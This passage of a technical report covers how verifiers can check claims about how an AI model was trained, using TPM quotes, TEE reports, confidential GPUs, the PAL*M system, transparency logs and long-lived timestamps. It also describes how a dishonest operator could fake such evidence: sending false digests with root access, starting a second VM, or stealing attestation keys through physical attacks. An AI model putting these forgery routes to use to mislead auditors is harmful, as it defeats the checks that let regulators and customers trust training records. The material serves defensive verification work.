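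The larger difficulty is that the operator keeps the machines after the visit. Sakurai's scheme assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them, but in a training inspection that organisation is the suspected party. The certificate remains valid if the operator later opens the case or moves the TPM, so the inspector would also need tamper-evident seals, repeat visits or cameras. Enrolment alone also wouldn't stop an operator with root access from making the false claim about A and B on a correctly enrolled server. The quote would prove only which server's TPM had received the digests.

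### Digests as an early commitment

The best use of these quotes is to commit the operator to one version of a file, which happens once the verifier has the file's SHA-256 digest. This works even if the verifier doesn't trust the operator's machine. The operator can still commit to a falsified file, but it has to do so before it knows what an auditor will ask.

Suppose the operator sends the verifier a quote containing A's digest before training begins, and another after each checkpoint. A year later, an auditor obtains the files, confirms that they match the digests, loads the first checkpoint and trains for the 2,500 steps that A specifies. If the operator had followed A, the result would be close to the second checkpoint. But the real run took 10,000 steps between those checkpoints, so the weights will almost certainly be too far apart. Every segment is false in this example, so the auditor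 can expose the false claim by testing any one of them, using a quarter of the declared run's compute.

A more careful operator would train with A for three segments and use B only in the fourth. A single random check would then have a one-in-four chance of finding the false segment. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation each check needs. *Training Witnesses* records a commitment for every update and replays a random 1 percent of updates during training. If k updates are false, the chance that none of them is replayed is 0.99^k, which is 37 percent for 100 false updates and less than 1 percent for 500.

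The added time and memory use were modest in tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the replay runs on the trainer's machine, so the result depends on the obfuscated program. An auditor that chooses the segments after receiving the digests and reruns them on its own hardware doesn't have to trust the program or the TPM.

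The operator can fill a register after training has finished, so the commitment dates only from when the verifier receives the digest. A digest emailed without a quote would bind a dishonest operator just as firmly. The TPM helps an honest operator by protecting the entries recorded between messages to the verifier against a later intruder.

An early commitment also lets a court that orders disclosure, or an employee who copies the real configuration, compare the files with a digest that the operator supplied before the dispute began. If the files show that the run used B, the earlier quote is evidence that the operator made a false statement, and the operator can't plausibly blame a later paperwork mix-up. The agreement under which the operator sends the digests should specify how long the operator must keep the checkpoints and training data, and who may ask to see them.

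## Binding the same digests to a TEE key

An operator that runs its own hypervisor can falsify anything a virtual TPM signs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by keeping the hypervisor out of the virtual machine. If the measuring agent runs inside the TEE with the training program, it can bind its digests to the processor's signed report on the machine by putting a hash of them in the report, signing them with a key the report certifies, or extending them into a register the report covers.

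### Digests in REPORTDATA

An attestation report has a field that software inside the TEE can fill. Intel calls it REPORTDATA, and it holds 64 bytes on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. This is enough for two SHA-256 digests, but a training claim needs more, so the agent hashes its whole list into one value. SHA-512 fills the field exactly:

```
L = nonce || config || manifest || image || start || final
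REPORTDATA = SHA-512(L)
```

Each name after the nonce stands for the digest of that item, with "start" and "final" for the weights before and after training. On TDX, the agent then obtains a signed quote as follows:

1. The agent passes REPORTDATA to the TDX module, the Intel software that separates confidential VMs from the hypervisor.
2. The processor produces a report containing REPORTDATA, a measurement of the VM's initial contents and the VM's runtime registers. It adds an authentication code made with a key that no software can read.
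3. The host carries the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs in a small TEE of its own.
4. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report's contents with an attestation key, whose certificate leads back to Intel.

The host handles the report in the third step, but if it changed anything, the authentication code would no longer match. The verifier checks the signature, compares the VM's measurement with a reference value, and checks that L hashes to the value in REPORTDATA. It has no event log to replay for the training digests, because L contains all of them.

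Because this method produces a single quote at the end, it leaves no record of a run that crashes. The agent can instead request a quote after every checkpoint and include the hash of the previous quote in L. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, producing a TDX quote and the matching GPU evidence took about a second, so 1,000 checkpoints would add roughly 17 minutes.

### A signing key made inside the TEE

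The agent can avoid repeated quotes by making its own key:

1. After launch, it generates a key pair in protected memory.
2. It sets REPORTDATA to SHA-512(nonce || public key) and obtains one quote.
3. The verifier checks the quote and accepts the public key as belonging to the approved image.
4. The agent signs a record for each checkpoint as training proceeds.

Each record should contain a running number, the hash of the previous record and the checkpoint's digest. The host carries the records out of the VM and can withhold any of them. The numbers and hashes would show a gap in the middle, and a signed end marker would show whether the last records were missing.

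The verifier also has to know how the approved program handles the key. If the program saves the private key to an unencrypted disk, the host can copy it. If the program signs any digest it receives, the operator can obtain a genuine signature on a false record. The quote also describes the VM only as it was when the agent requested the quote, so someone who later broke into the VM through a software flaw could sign with the same key.

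A reboot destroys a key held only in memory, so the agent then has to generate a new key and get a new quote. The first record signed with the new key should contain the hash of the last record signed with the old one.

### Digests in an RTMR

TDX also gives each confidential VM four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which work like PCRs but use SHA-384:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old || digest)

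Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes an interface, added in version 6.16, that presents the registers as files. Reading a file returns the register's value, and writing exactly 48 bytes to it extends the register. The measurement of the VM's initial contents, called MRTD, is read-only. Firmware and boot software normally use the first three registers, so the agent can use the fourth, RTMR3. With the labelled lines from the earlier example, the first entry would be:

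```
cd /sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements
printf 'job17:config:<digest>' | openssl dgst -sha384 -binary \
  > rtmr3:sha384
```

In *tsm-mr*, the cover letter for the kernel changes behind this interface, Xing describes a similar use, in which software measures a container image before running it. As with a PCR, the agent has to keep a log for the verifier to replay. Every TDX quote covers all four registers, which leaves REPORTDATA free for the nonce.

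No command resets an RTMR while the VM exists, but each new VM starts with fresh registers. A TDX quote also has no equivalent of the TPM's reset counter. An operator could therefore train on forbidden data in one VM, start another from the same image, and show the verifier only the second VM's quote.

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers of this kind, but both platforms have fields that the host fills at launch and nobody can change afterwards. Xing suggests using these fields to check a VM's configuration. The operator could put the digest of the job configuration in one of them, and the approved image could refuse to run any job whose configuration doesn't match it.

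### What the host can no longer do

Like a PCR extend, an RTMR extend does not check what the digest represents. TDX hashes whatever 48 bytes it receives, so a program with root inside the VM can send the digest of configuration A while training with configuration B. An operator who can log in to the confidential VM can make the same false claims as one with root on an ordinary host, so the image must still deny the operator access.

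The difference lies in what someone who controls the host can do to a VM that runs such an image:

| What the host tries | vTPM run by the hypervisor | Agent inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Write a digest to the register | Succeeds | Fails, because only software in the VM can extend an RTMR |
| Alter the agent in memory | Succeeds | Fails, because the processor blocks access |
| Sign with the attestation key | Succeeds | Fails, because the host has no access to the key |
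| Start an altered image | Can hide it with false boot values | Changes the measurement in the report |
| Change training files on disk | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the agent hashes the data as the program reads it |
| Stop the VM or withhold its records | Succeeds | Succeeds |

This protection allows a developer to produce useful evidence on machines it runs itself, provided that the TEE works as its maker intended.

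### A vTPM inside a confidential VM

Azure's confidential VMs combine a TPM quote with a TEE report. Microsoft runs the vTPM in a paravisor, a layer of its own software inside the TEE, beneath the customer's operating system. The vTPM produces ordinary quotes, so an agent written for a TPM needs little change. The TEE report's REPORTDATA field contains the hash of a list of claims that includes the vTPM's public attestation key.

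| | TPM quote | Hardware report |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The vTPM's attestation key | A key certified by AMD or Intel |
| What the signature covers | Selected PCRs, with the operating system's boot measurements and any training digests | The paravisor with its vTPM, the firmware, and the hash of the claims that contain the vTPM's public key |
| Layer the verifier has to trust | The paravisor, to protect the registers and key; the agent, to send true digests | The processor, its firmware and its maker's certificates |

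To check the two together, a verifier:

1. traces the hardware report's signature to AMD or Intel;
2. compares the paravisor's measurement with a reference value;
3. hashes the claims, compares the result with REPORTDATA, and takes the vTPM's public key from the claims;
4. uses that key to check the TPM quote, then replays the event log.

Without the third step, the verifier would not know that the vTPM was inside a TEE. Intel's verification service enforces this link by rejecting evidence from an Azure vTPM if the TDX evidence is missing (Intel, 2025). Azure also issues a certificate for the vTPM's key, but a verifier who checks only that certificate is trusting Microsoft, as users of AICert do.

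Even with the hardware report, the verifier must trust the paravisor. The paravisor's measurement identifies a particular version, and the verifier must either review that version's code or trust Microsoft to have written it correctly. This is still better than a vTPM in the hypervisor, because Microsoft would have to run an altered paravisor to forge a quote through it, and the hardware report would then contain a different measurement.

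A training agent in a confidential VM should record its digests in one of PCRs 0 to 15. Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs*, which explains how to extend a register with a file's hash and obtain a quote, recommends PCR 23 for data measured at run time, but software in the VM can reset that register on a standard TPM. Microsoft's claims have room for 64 bytes of the customer's own data, so an agent on Azure could put a hash of its digests there instead of using a PCR.

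### Evidence from the GPU

A processor's TEE does not automatically include the GPU. Even if the agent sends correct inputs to an unprotected GPU, the host can interfere with the calculations and return different weights. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode and can produce their own attestation reports.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Software in the confidential VM sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns measurements of its state and the nonce, both signed with an attestation key it generated at boot. A permanent identity key inside the GPU certifies the attestation key, and Nvidia's certificates let the verifier trace the identity key to a genuine device in confidential mode.

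The verifier then needs a link between this report and the VM that did the training. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report and machine details into the user data field of the TDX quote, so one signature covers both. The field holds only 64 bytes, so a design like this has to put a hash of the report there and send the full report separately.

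### PAL*M: a training claim from a hostile host

Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL*M, published in January 2026, to make claims about training when the adversary controls the host. They assume the adversary can choose which VM image to start, change files on the disk and alter network traffic. They trust the processor, the TDX module and the H100 GPU to work as described. They exclude denial of service, physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

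A PAL*M run starts with a request from an initiator, who may be a customer or the developer:

1. The host starts the PAL*M image in a confidential VM and assigns a GPU to it. The VM and the GPU agree on session keys, so that the host cannot read or change their traffic.
2. The initiator names an operation, such as training or fine-tuning, and supplies a challenge and the inputs. The host saves these to disk.
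3. The VM hashes the inputs as it loads them into protected memory.
4. The VM and the GPU carry out the operation, and the VM hashes the result.
5. The VM puts the operation, the challenge and the digests into REPORTDATA and obtains a quote. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.
6. The initiator gives the quote to a verifier, who compares its digests with reference values from a trusted authority.

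For a training run, the digests cover the configuration, model architecture, tokenizer, dataset and finished model. The operator can keep the dataset and weights secret from the verifier and still show, for example, that the dataset matches one an auditor has approved.

The verifier usually isn't present when the run begins, so PAL*M derives the challenge from a timestamp. For claims about a model's answers, PAL*M suggests that the verifier publish nonces that expire, which makes it harder for an operator to repeat a test and present only the best result. Training has the same weakness because an operator can run the approved image many times.

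### Hashing records as the program reads them

Large datasets don't fit in the VM's memory, so the program reads records from a disk that the host controls. PAL*M hashes each record as the program reads it, so that the host can't change a record after it is hashed.

The order-independent hash it uses is called a multiset hash:

MSH(D) = h(d_1 || 1) × h(d_2 || 2) × ... × h(d_n || n) mod q

Here d_i is the i-th record, h maps a record and its index to a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The VM stores one running product and multiplies it by a new factor for each record it reads.

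The record numbers prevent the host from swapping records. If the program asks for record 3 and the host supplies record 7, the VM multiplies by h(d_7 || 3) instead of h(d_3 || 3), and the final product is wrong. If the hash left out the numbers, the host could swap the two records without changing the product, and so influence the order in which the model saw them.

For the same reason, a verifier can't use the product to determine the order in which the program read the records. The verifier has to get that order from the random seed and the approved code. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. If a run needs only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record.

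A dataset's publisher has probably supplied an ordinary SHA-256 digest, which a verifier cannot compare with the product. PAL*M can read the dataset once, compute both values and issue a quote over the pair. A verifier can reuse that quote for every later run on the same data.

### The formal check

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They modelled four versions, with the dataset in memory or on disk and with public or secret results. For each version, Tamarin confirmed that an attacker could not obtain the signing keys, forge a quote that a verifier would accept, or replace the result.

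In the Tamarin model, the TDX module, the quoting enclave and the PAL*M VM are assumed to be trustworthy, and the VM and the GPU are a single unit. Training is an abstract function from inputs to outputs, so Tamarin could not have found a mistake in the training code. A verifier still has to know which image measurement to expect.

In the model, the VM requests records in numerical order. A separate pen-and-paper proof covers records that arrive in any order. It shows that a host that substitutes a record and still reaches the correct product must have found a collision in the multiset hash.

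### What PAL*M adds to the running time

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL*M on a server with one H100. The table gives some of their results:

| Task | Without PAL*M's measurements | With them | Added time as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| GPT-2 training, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
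| Dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% |

The overhead of PAL*M was at most 2.27 percent of the total time when fine-tuning any of the three models tested. Reporting overhead as a share of the total time, rather than of the time without PAL*M, makes large overheads look smaller. Computing the dataset statistics took 74 percent longer with PAL*M than without it.

The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record. Training GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record, so the hash added little. The statistics task took less than 4 milliseconds per record, and the hash was a large part of the total. A version based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead in this task by 47 percent. The overhead matters less if many later runs can reuse the same result.

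All the baseline runs used TDX and a confidential GPU, so the table doesn't show the overhead of those protections. The tests used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and training on each record would take longer with a larger model.

### What Laminator and Atlas leave outside

PAL*M builds on *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), with which it shares some authors. *LAMINATOR* puts the digests of the training data, configuration and model into a quote from Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. All the work has to run inside that program on the processor, which excludes the GPU and makes the system impractical for language models. Intel also plans to replace SGX with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

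*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs each stage of a model's development in a TDX machine and signs the digests of the stage's inputs and outputs with a key made inside a TEE. Each signed record also contains the hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. A public log stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree.

In preliminary tests that included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time. But it doesn't attest the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas hashes whole files, which leaves a gap between hashing a record and training on it.

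### Checking an ordinary GPU from the processor

Many data centres have GPUs without a confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping these GPUs outside the TEE and checking samples of their work. The scheme is for differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise to the updates. A company might secretly leave out the noise to get a better model.

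In this design, the processor's TEE holds the model, the optimizer state and the source of randomness. At each step, the GPU calculates the gradients used to update the weights and limits how much each record contributes to them. The TEE repeats this calculation for randomly chosen steps, then adds noise and updates the model. The GPU has to commit to its results without any information about which ones the TEE will check.

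For language models, the scheme took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than ordinary private training on GPUs. Training entirely in the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on GPUs.

Random checks can miss a small number of false steps. Ge and colleagues tested attacks that tried to steer the model towards one trained without privacy, and found that a cheating company gained little from fewer than 50 false steps. They acknowledge that other attacks might do better. The GPU and the processor also round numbers differently, so the TEE has to accept small differences between their results, and an attacker could exploit this tolerance at every step. The scheme keeps a running total of the differences it finds and limits how large they can become.

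The same assurance would be harder to give for ordinary training. Private training limits the effect of each record, and so limits how far one false step can move the model. Without that limit, a few false steps might be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Approved code and flawed platforms

A TEE protects a training program whether or not the program is correct. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". For example, PAL*M's dataset hash would still match if the approved program discarded half the records after reading them.

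The TEE itself can also have flaws. Google's *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a joint review with Intel, found one vulnerability that gave the hypervisor complete control over a confidential VM and four others that could leak the TDX module's memory. Intel can fix flaws found in such reviews, and a verifier can then reject quotes from machines with older versions.

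Some flaws undermine that remedy. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a software-only attack could extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. AMD derives a separate signing key for each firmware version so that old firmware cannot pass for new. Someone with the root secret could also derive the keys for newer versions, so a verifier could not trust the version in a report. *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, which could let a malicious hypervisor change a VM's memory or forge valid reports. A verifier therefore has to follow security notices for each processor model as well as check signatures.

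### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

PAL*M excludes physical attacks from its threat model, but an operator with its own data centre can open the servers. Sakurai describes two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets through a device placed between the memory and the rest of the machine. On Intel's platforms, those secrets can include the attestation key. With that key, an operator could sign a report for a training run that never took place, and its certificate chain would still lead to Intel.

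According to SC Media, the TEE.fail researchers found that stolen keys could also defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs, and neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Sakurai expects no robust hardware fix soon, because it would require changing how processors encrypt memory. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated how to forge TDX attestation reports with a small, inexpensive device that interferes with writes to memory.

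These results matter more for training claims than for most uses of a TEE. A bank that rents a confidential VM worries about an attacker inside the cloud company, and the company's physical security offers some protection. But a developer making a training claim may own the data center, in which case the building's security doesn't protect the verifier from the developer.

One response is to establish who has custody of the machine. AMD can give a cloud provider its own signing key for SEV-SNP reports, so a verifier can tell which provider a report came from. Sakurai also discusses a design by Rezabek and colleagues that joins a TEE to a TPM. The TEE's report authenticates the key of a vTPM on the host, and the cloud provider certifies that this vTPM belongs to its fleet. This prevents an attacker from presenting a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. Neither this design nor Sakurai's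 own scheme helps when the organisation making the training claim also signs the certificate.

Another response is to make tampering visible. In *Part II* of a series on hardware for enforcing AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a sealed enclosure around each AI chip. For checking past training, they consider it enough that nobody can tamper with many chips without leaving evidence. They call software in existing TEEs the most straightforward option, but say it depends on the limited hardware security of current devices.

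### Trust in the manufacturers

A TEE replaces trust in the operator's host with trust in the companies that make the hardware. The verifier has to assume that AMD or Intel has put no backdoor in the processor, protects its root keys and issues certificates only for genuine chips. A claim like PAL*M's requires similar assumptions about Nvidia. On Azure, the verifier also has to trust Microsoft because it provides the paravisor.

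*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer from working with an intelligence agency to issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. This possibility is remote when a company is reporting to its customers, but harder to dismiss in an agreement between governments, since one side's companies may make all the processors. TPMs have the same problem, since a manufacturer could also certify a fake TPM.

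SEV-SNP reports are signed with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, so a verifier who wants to rely on a report for many years should take the same precautions as with an older TPM quote.

### Training across many machines

PAL*M's tests used a single GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that in a larger run, each machine could attest its own part of the dataset. Since the multiset hash is a product, the verifier could multiply the machines' hashes to get the hash of the whole dataset. They leave the harder case, where some machines are corrupt, to later research.

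In most large runs, the machines combine their gradients at every step. A machine outside the TEEs could train on forbidden data and send its gradients to the other machines, whose records would still list only approved files. To prevent this, each confidential VM would have to check the quotes of all the machines it exchanges gradients with and refuse unencrypted connections.

Current hardware makes this exchange slower. In large clusters, network cards can normally read GPU memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU at both ends. The paper does not measure the delay. A newer standard called TDISP could bring the network card inside the protected area, but the tested system did not yet support it.

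### What confidential GPUs cost

Asad and Grunseid, who published their study through the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The training results were:

| Model and number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
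| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts, mostly idle at each step | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic on each GPU was as fast as before. Encrypting the traffic between the GPUs caused the whole delay. Running a finished model involves less of this traffic, and the slowdown was only 1 to 3 percent with suitable settings, although it could reach 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

An overhead of 10 to 13 percent lengthens a 90-day training run to 99 to 102 days, before any further slowdown from connecting several servers. A TPM adds none of this overhead because it leaves the training itself unchanged. It also works with older GPUs such as the A100, which have no confidential mode.

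Some developers will therefore prefer a TPM, which can be a reasonable choice on rented machines. If the image keeps the developer out and an independent cloud company runs the host, a TEE mainly adds protection against that company and anyone who breaks into its systems. The extra cost of a TEE is much easier to justify when the developer runs its own hypervisor and vTPM, because the developer would then need a flaw in the platform or a physical attack to forge a training record.

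## Checking a training claim and wording it

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024; IETF RFC 9683) describes a procedure for establishing which software a router or switch started. A verifier of a training claim also has to check the measuring agent and the training files.

The verifier should check the claim on its own computer. It should also decide beforehand what it will accept, because it can too easily explain away a mismatch if it sets the rules afterward. Fedorkow and colleagues require a written policy because reference values from different sources can conflict with each other or with the evidence.

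### The steps in order

| Step | How failure shows | What a pass permits the verifier to say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the TPM and the machine | The certificates name different devices, or none names a machine | "This TPM belongs to this server" |
| 2. Check the key chain and signature | The chain ends at an unknown root, a certificate was revoked, or the signature is invalid | "This TPM signed this quote" |
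| 3. Check the nonce, time and reset counters | The nonce is wrong, the answer is late, or the counter has changed | "It signed after our request, with no reboot since the previous quote" |
| 4. Compare the boot PCRs with reference values | A value is on no approved list | "The machine started this image" |
| 5. Replay the log | The result differs from the signed value | "The register received these digests in this order" |
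| 6. Confirm that only the approved agent could extend the register | A review of the image finds another way to reach the TPM | "The approved agent sent these digests" |
| 7. Match the digests to files | A file has a different digest | "These are the files that the digests describe" |

For the first step, the verifier of a network device uses the device's identity certificate to open an encrypted connection to the device with the expected serial number, then requests the quote. If the attestation key's certificate has a different serial number or issuer from the identity certificate, the quote may come from another machine. A server without these two certificates needs a platform certificate or an inspector's statement. With a rented virtual machine, the verifier can often establish only which cloud provider runs the vTPM.

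In the second step, the verifier needs the quote exactly as the TPM produced it. Converting it to another format invalidates the signature, so even an honest operator who sends a reformatted copy will fail the check.

The third step needs a time limit as well as a nonce. Fedorkow and colleagues treat a quote as stale if too much time passes between the request and the answer. The verifier should also compare the reset counters in all the quotes from the run, and the operator has to account for any change with a linked segment.

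A boot value can match known good software, known bad software or neither. If a register matches a known good value, the verifier doesn't need the log for that register. If it doesn't match, the log may show a harmless cause. For example, the registers can record that a machine started from a removable drive. One administrator would call that a violation and another an authorized repair.

The sixth step is a code review, so no program will print an error when it fails. The reviewer looks for remote logins, management agents that accept commands, and training scripts that can open the TPM device directly. If the fourth step has failed, the reviewer doesn't know which code to read.

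In the last step, a mismatch can result from a different encoding or from converting the model before release. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an expired proposal to the IETF, suggests a signed record for conversions to lower precision. The record contains digests of the original weights, the converted file and the conversion tool, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Customers can use it to connect the released file to the training checkpoint, to the extent that they trust the signer.

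### An invented case: valid signatures and an unknown image

Larkfield is an invented company that fine-tunes a model on a rented server. It says that the server ran version 2.3 of a locked training image, for which an independent group publishes the source code and reference values. The verifier sends a nonce and gets these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates and signature | Valid, leading to the cloud provider's root |
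| Nonce and reset counter | Correct, with no reboot since the first quote |
| PCRs 0 to 3 | Match the provider's firmware |
| PCR 4 | Matches no published image |
| Log | Replays to the signed values |
| Configuration, manifest and checkpoints | Match the files that Larkfield supplied |

Five good results out of six do not mean that the claim is mostly confirmed, because an unknown program could have sent the correct digests of files that the training run never used. The matches in the last row therefore provide little evidence about the training.

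The unknown value doesn't prove that Larkfield cheated either. The log replays correctly, so the verifier can compare it with the published list of boot measurements and find the first entry that differs. Here it is the digest of the boot file, which contains the kernel. Larkfield may have installed a security update or altered the agent.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a way to handle such cases. Its checking system can allow an artifact, block it or place it in quarantine, and it uses quarantine when the evidence is insufficient. The system also records what is missing and what would resolve the problem. In Larkfield's case, the record would ask for the image and its build files. Until they arrive, the verifier could fairly sign this:

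> On 9 November 2026, a virtual TPM certified by the cloud provider signed a quote that contains our nonce and covers the digests in Annex A. The files that Larkfield gave us match those digests. The machine had started software that we could not identify, so we do not know which program sent the digests. We therefore give no opinion on how Larkfield trained the model.

Suppose Larkfield then supplies the image. The verifier rebuilds it and gets the same PCR 4 value as in the quote. The new image contains a kernel update, as Larkfield had said, but also a remote login service that an engineer had added for debugging. The verifier can now identify the software, but the sixth step fails because anyone with access to that service might have sent the digests.

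### Stronger sentences

If PCR 4 had matched version 2.3 and the verifier had reviewed that version's code, it could have signed a stronger statement:

> The machine had started image 2.3. We reviewed this image and rebuilt it from source, and it gives Larkfield no way to log in. If the cloud provider ran its hypervisor and virtual TPM honestly, and nobody broke into the running system, the program in this image trained the base model in Annex B on the files in Annex A and produced the checkpoint in Annex C.

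A key created inside a TEE removes the condition about the hypervisor but adds conditions about the hardware:

> The processor's report certifies that the program we reviewed held the key that signed these records. If the processor and GPU work as their makers describe, and nobody tampered with them or broke into the protected virtual machine, then this program trained the base model in Annex B on the files in Annex A and produced the checkpoint in Annex C. This holds even if Larkfield controlled the host.

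The conditions belong in the same sentence as the conclusion, because a sales page or a court filing may quote the sentence without its footnotes. Both statements also name the base model, because the verifier has not examined its earlier training. "Larkfield trained the model only on these files" would be false if the base model had learned from anything else. None of this evidence shows that Larkfield trained no other model.

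### Readers who sent no nonce

A customer who downloads Larkfield's model in 2029 can repeat most of the steps, but a nonce that Larkfield chose is no evidence of the quote's date. A new quote wouldn't help, because a reboot will have cleared the training digests from the register.

For later readers, the operator can include in the quote a public value that nobody could have predicted. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes epoch IDs, which a distributor sends to many parties at once, as an alternative to individual nonces. A reader who can look up when the distributor released the value knows that the quote was made after that time.

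A trusted timestamp shows the latest time at which the TPM could have made the quote. The operator sends a hash of the quote to a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. If the public value appeared at 09:00 and the authority signed at 09:10, the TPM made the quote within those ten minutes. The reader has to trust both the distributor and the authority. The IETF's *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, an expired draft, combines the two roles so that logs can provide evidence of a machine's past states without a challenge from the verifier.

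These dates apply to the quote, not the training, because an operator can fill the register after training. A timestamp is more useful on a quote the operator takes before training starts, because it lets readers check years later that the operator committed early.

### What a public log adds

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. The best-known one lists website certificates, and its designers were responding to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a certificate authority. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes recording model signatures in a log run by Sigstore, so that users can confirm they have the same version of a model as everyone else.

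For a training claim, the log would hold the hash of each quote. A regulator and a customer could then confirm that the operator had shown them the same record. If each entry also identifies the previous quote, a reader can search for branches the operator had not mentioned by looking for two runs that continue from the same quote. The operator can also watch for quotes it did not request, which may mean an intruder is using its key.

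The log does not check whether an entry is true. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the log's benefit as detection, which requires somebody to read it. The operator can also leave a run out. A contract can reduce this problem by stating that quotes count only if the operator logged them within a day.

Publishers may also not bother to sign their models. Hugging Face lets developers sign their changes to a model, but according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, fewer than 2 percent of the models there use this feature.

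### Records to keep

A later reader can repeat the checks only if someone has kept the evidence. The operator is the party under suspicion, so the verifier or an independent archive should hold its own copy of everything except the largest files.

| Record | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Quotes and signatures in their original bytes | Check any signature |
| Nonces, with who chose them and when | Tell whether a quote was fresh |
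| Complete logs for every quoted register | Find out which digests the register received |
| All certificates, with the revocation lists of the time | Trace the key to a genuine TPM |
| The image, its source code and its build files | Learn what software a boot value represents |
| Manifests, encoding rules and any secret values added before hashing | Connect the digests to files |
| Training data and checkpoints | Rerun part of the training |
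| The verifier's policy and report | See what the first verifier checked and accepted |

Most of this takes little space, and only the data and the checkpoints are expensive to store. For the earlier job with 64 hosts and 1,000 checkpoints, the SHA-256 digests in the logs come to about 4 megabytes. An image may take a few gigabytes.

Operators and cloud providers replace their keys, so a reader in 2029 may no longer find the old certificates on their websites. Sharif proposes that providers keep an archive of retired keys so that people can check old signatures. Under the same proposal, users would reject anything signed with a revoked key. This rule suits live traffic but is too strict for an archive, because a signature made long before the key was stolen may be sound. If the archive records when the theft occurred and the quote has an earlier timestamp, a reader can still accept the quote.

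### How long the signatures last

Attestation keys commonly use RSA or ECDSA. Version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's profile for PC TPMs requires RSA keys of 3,072 bits and the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384. A large quantum computer could break both kinds of signature.

A mathematical advance could also break them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses that are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name any algorithms, so a verifier cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect TPM signatures. The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Their statement is a good reason to protect quotes that people will need for many years, but not a reason to reject existing ones.

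If the signing algorithm is broken, old quotes become doubtful as well as new ones. Someone who could compute an attestation key from its public half could sign a new quote and claim that it dates from 2026, and the quote contains no calendar date that would expose the forgery. But if a quote has a reliable timestamp from before anyone could break the algorithm, a reader knows that it was not forged this way later.

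The timestamp is also a signature and can become just as weak. The archive should therefore renew it while the old one is still sound:

1. Collect the quote, its signature, the certificates, the logs and the old timestamp.
2. Hash the collection with SHA-256 or a stronger function.
3. Obtain a timestamp on that hash from an authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm.
4. Repeat this before the newer signature algorithm or the hash function becomes unsafe.

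The operator can't have the TPM sign the old quote again with a better key, because the registers no longer hold the same values. A fresh timestamp is usually the only way to preserve the quote. A timestamp obtained after the algorithm is broken would not help, since the quote might already be a forgery.

TPMs built to version 185 of the TPM Library specification can sign with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. The PC profile requires one of the algorithm's two larger versions, whose signatures are 3,309 or 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256. ML-DSA signs the whole message, while the older methods sign a digest, so the Trusted Computing Group added new commands for it. Verifiers will need to update their software.

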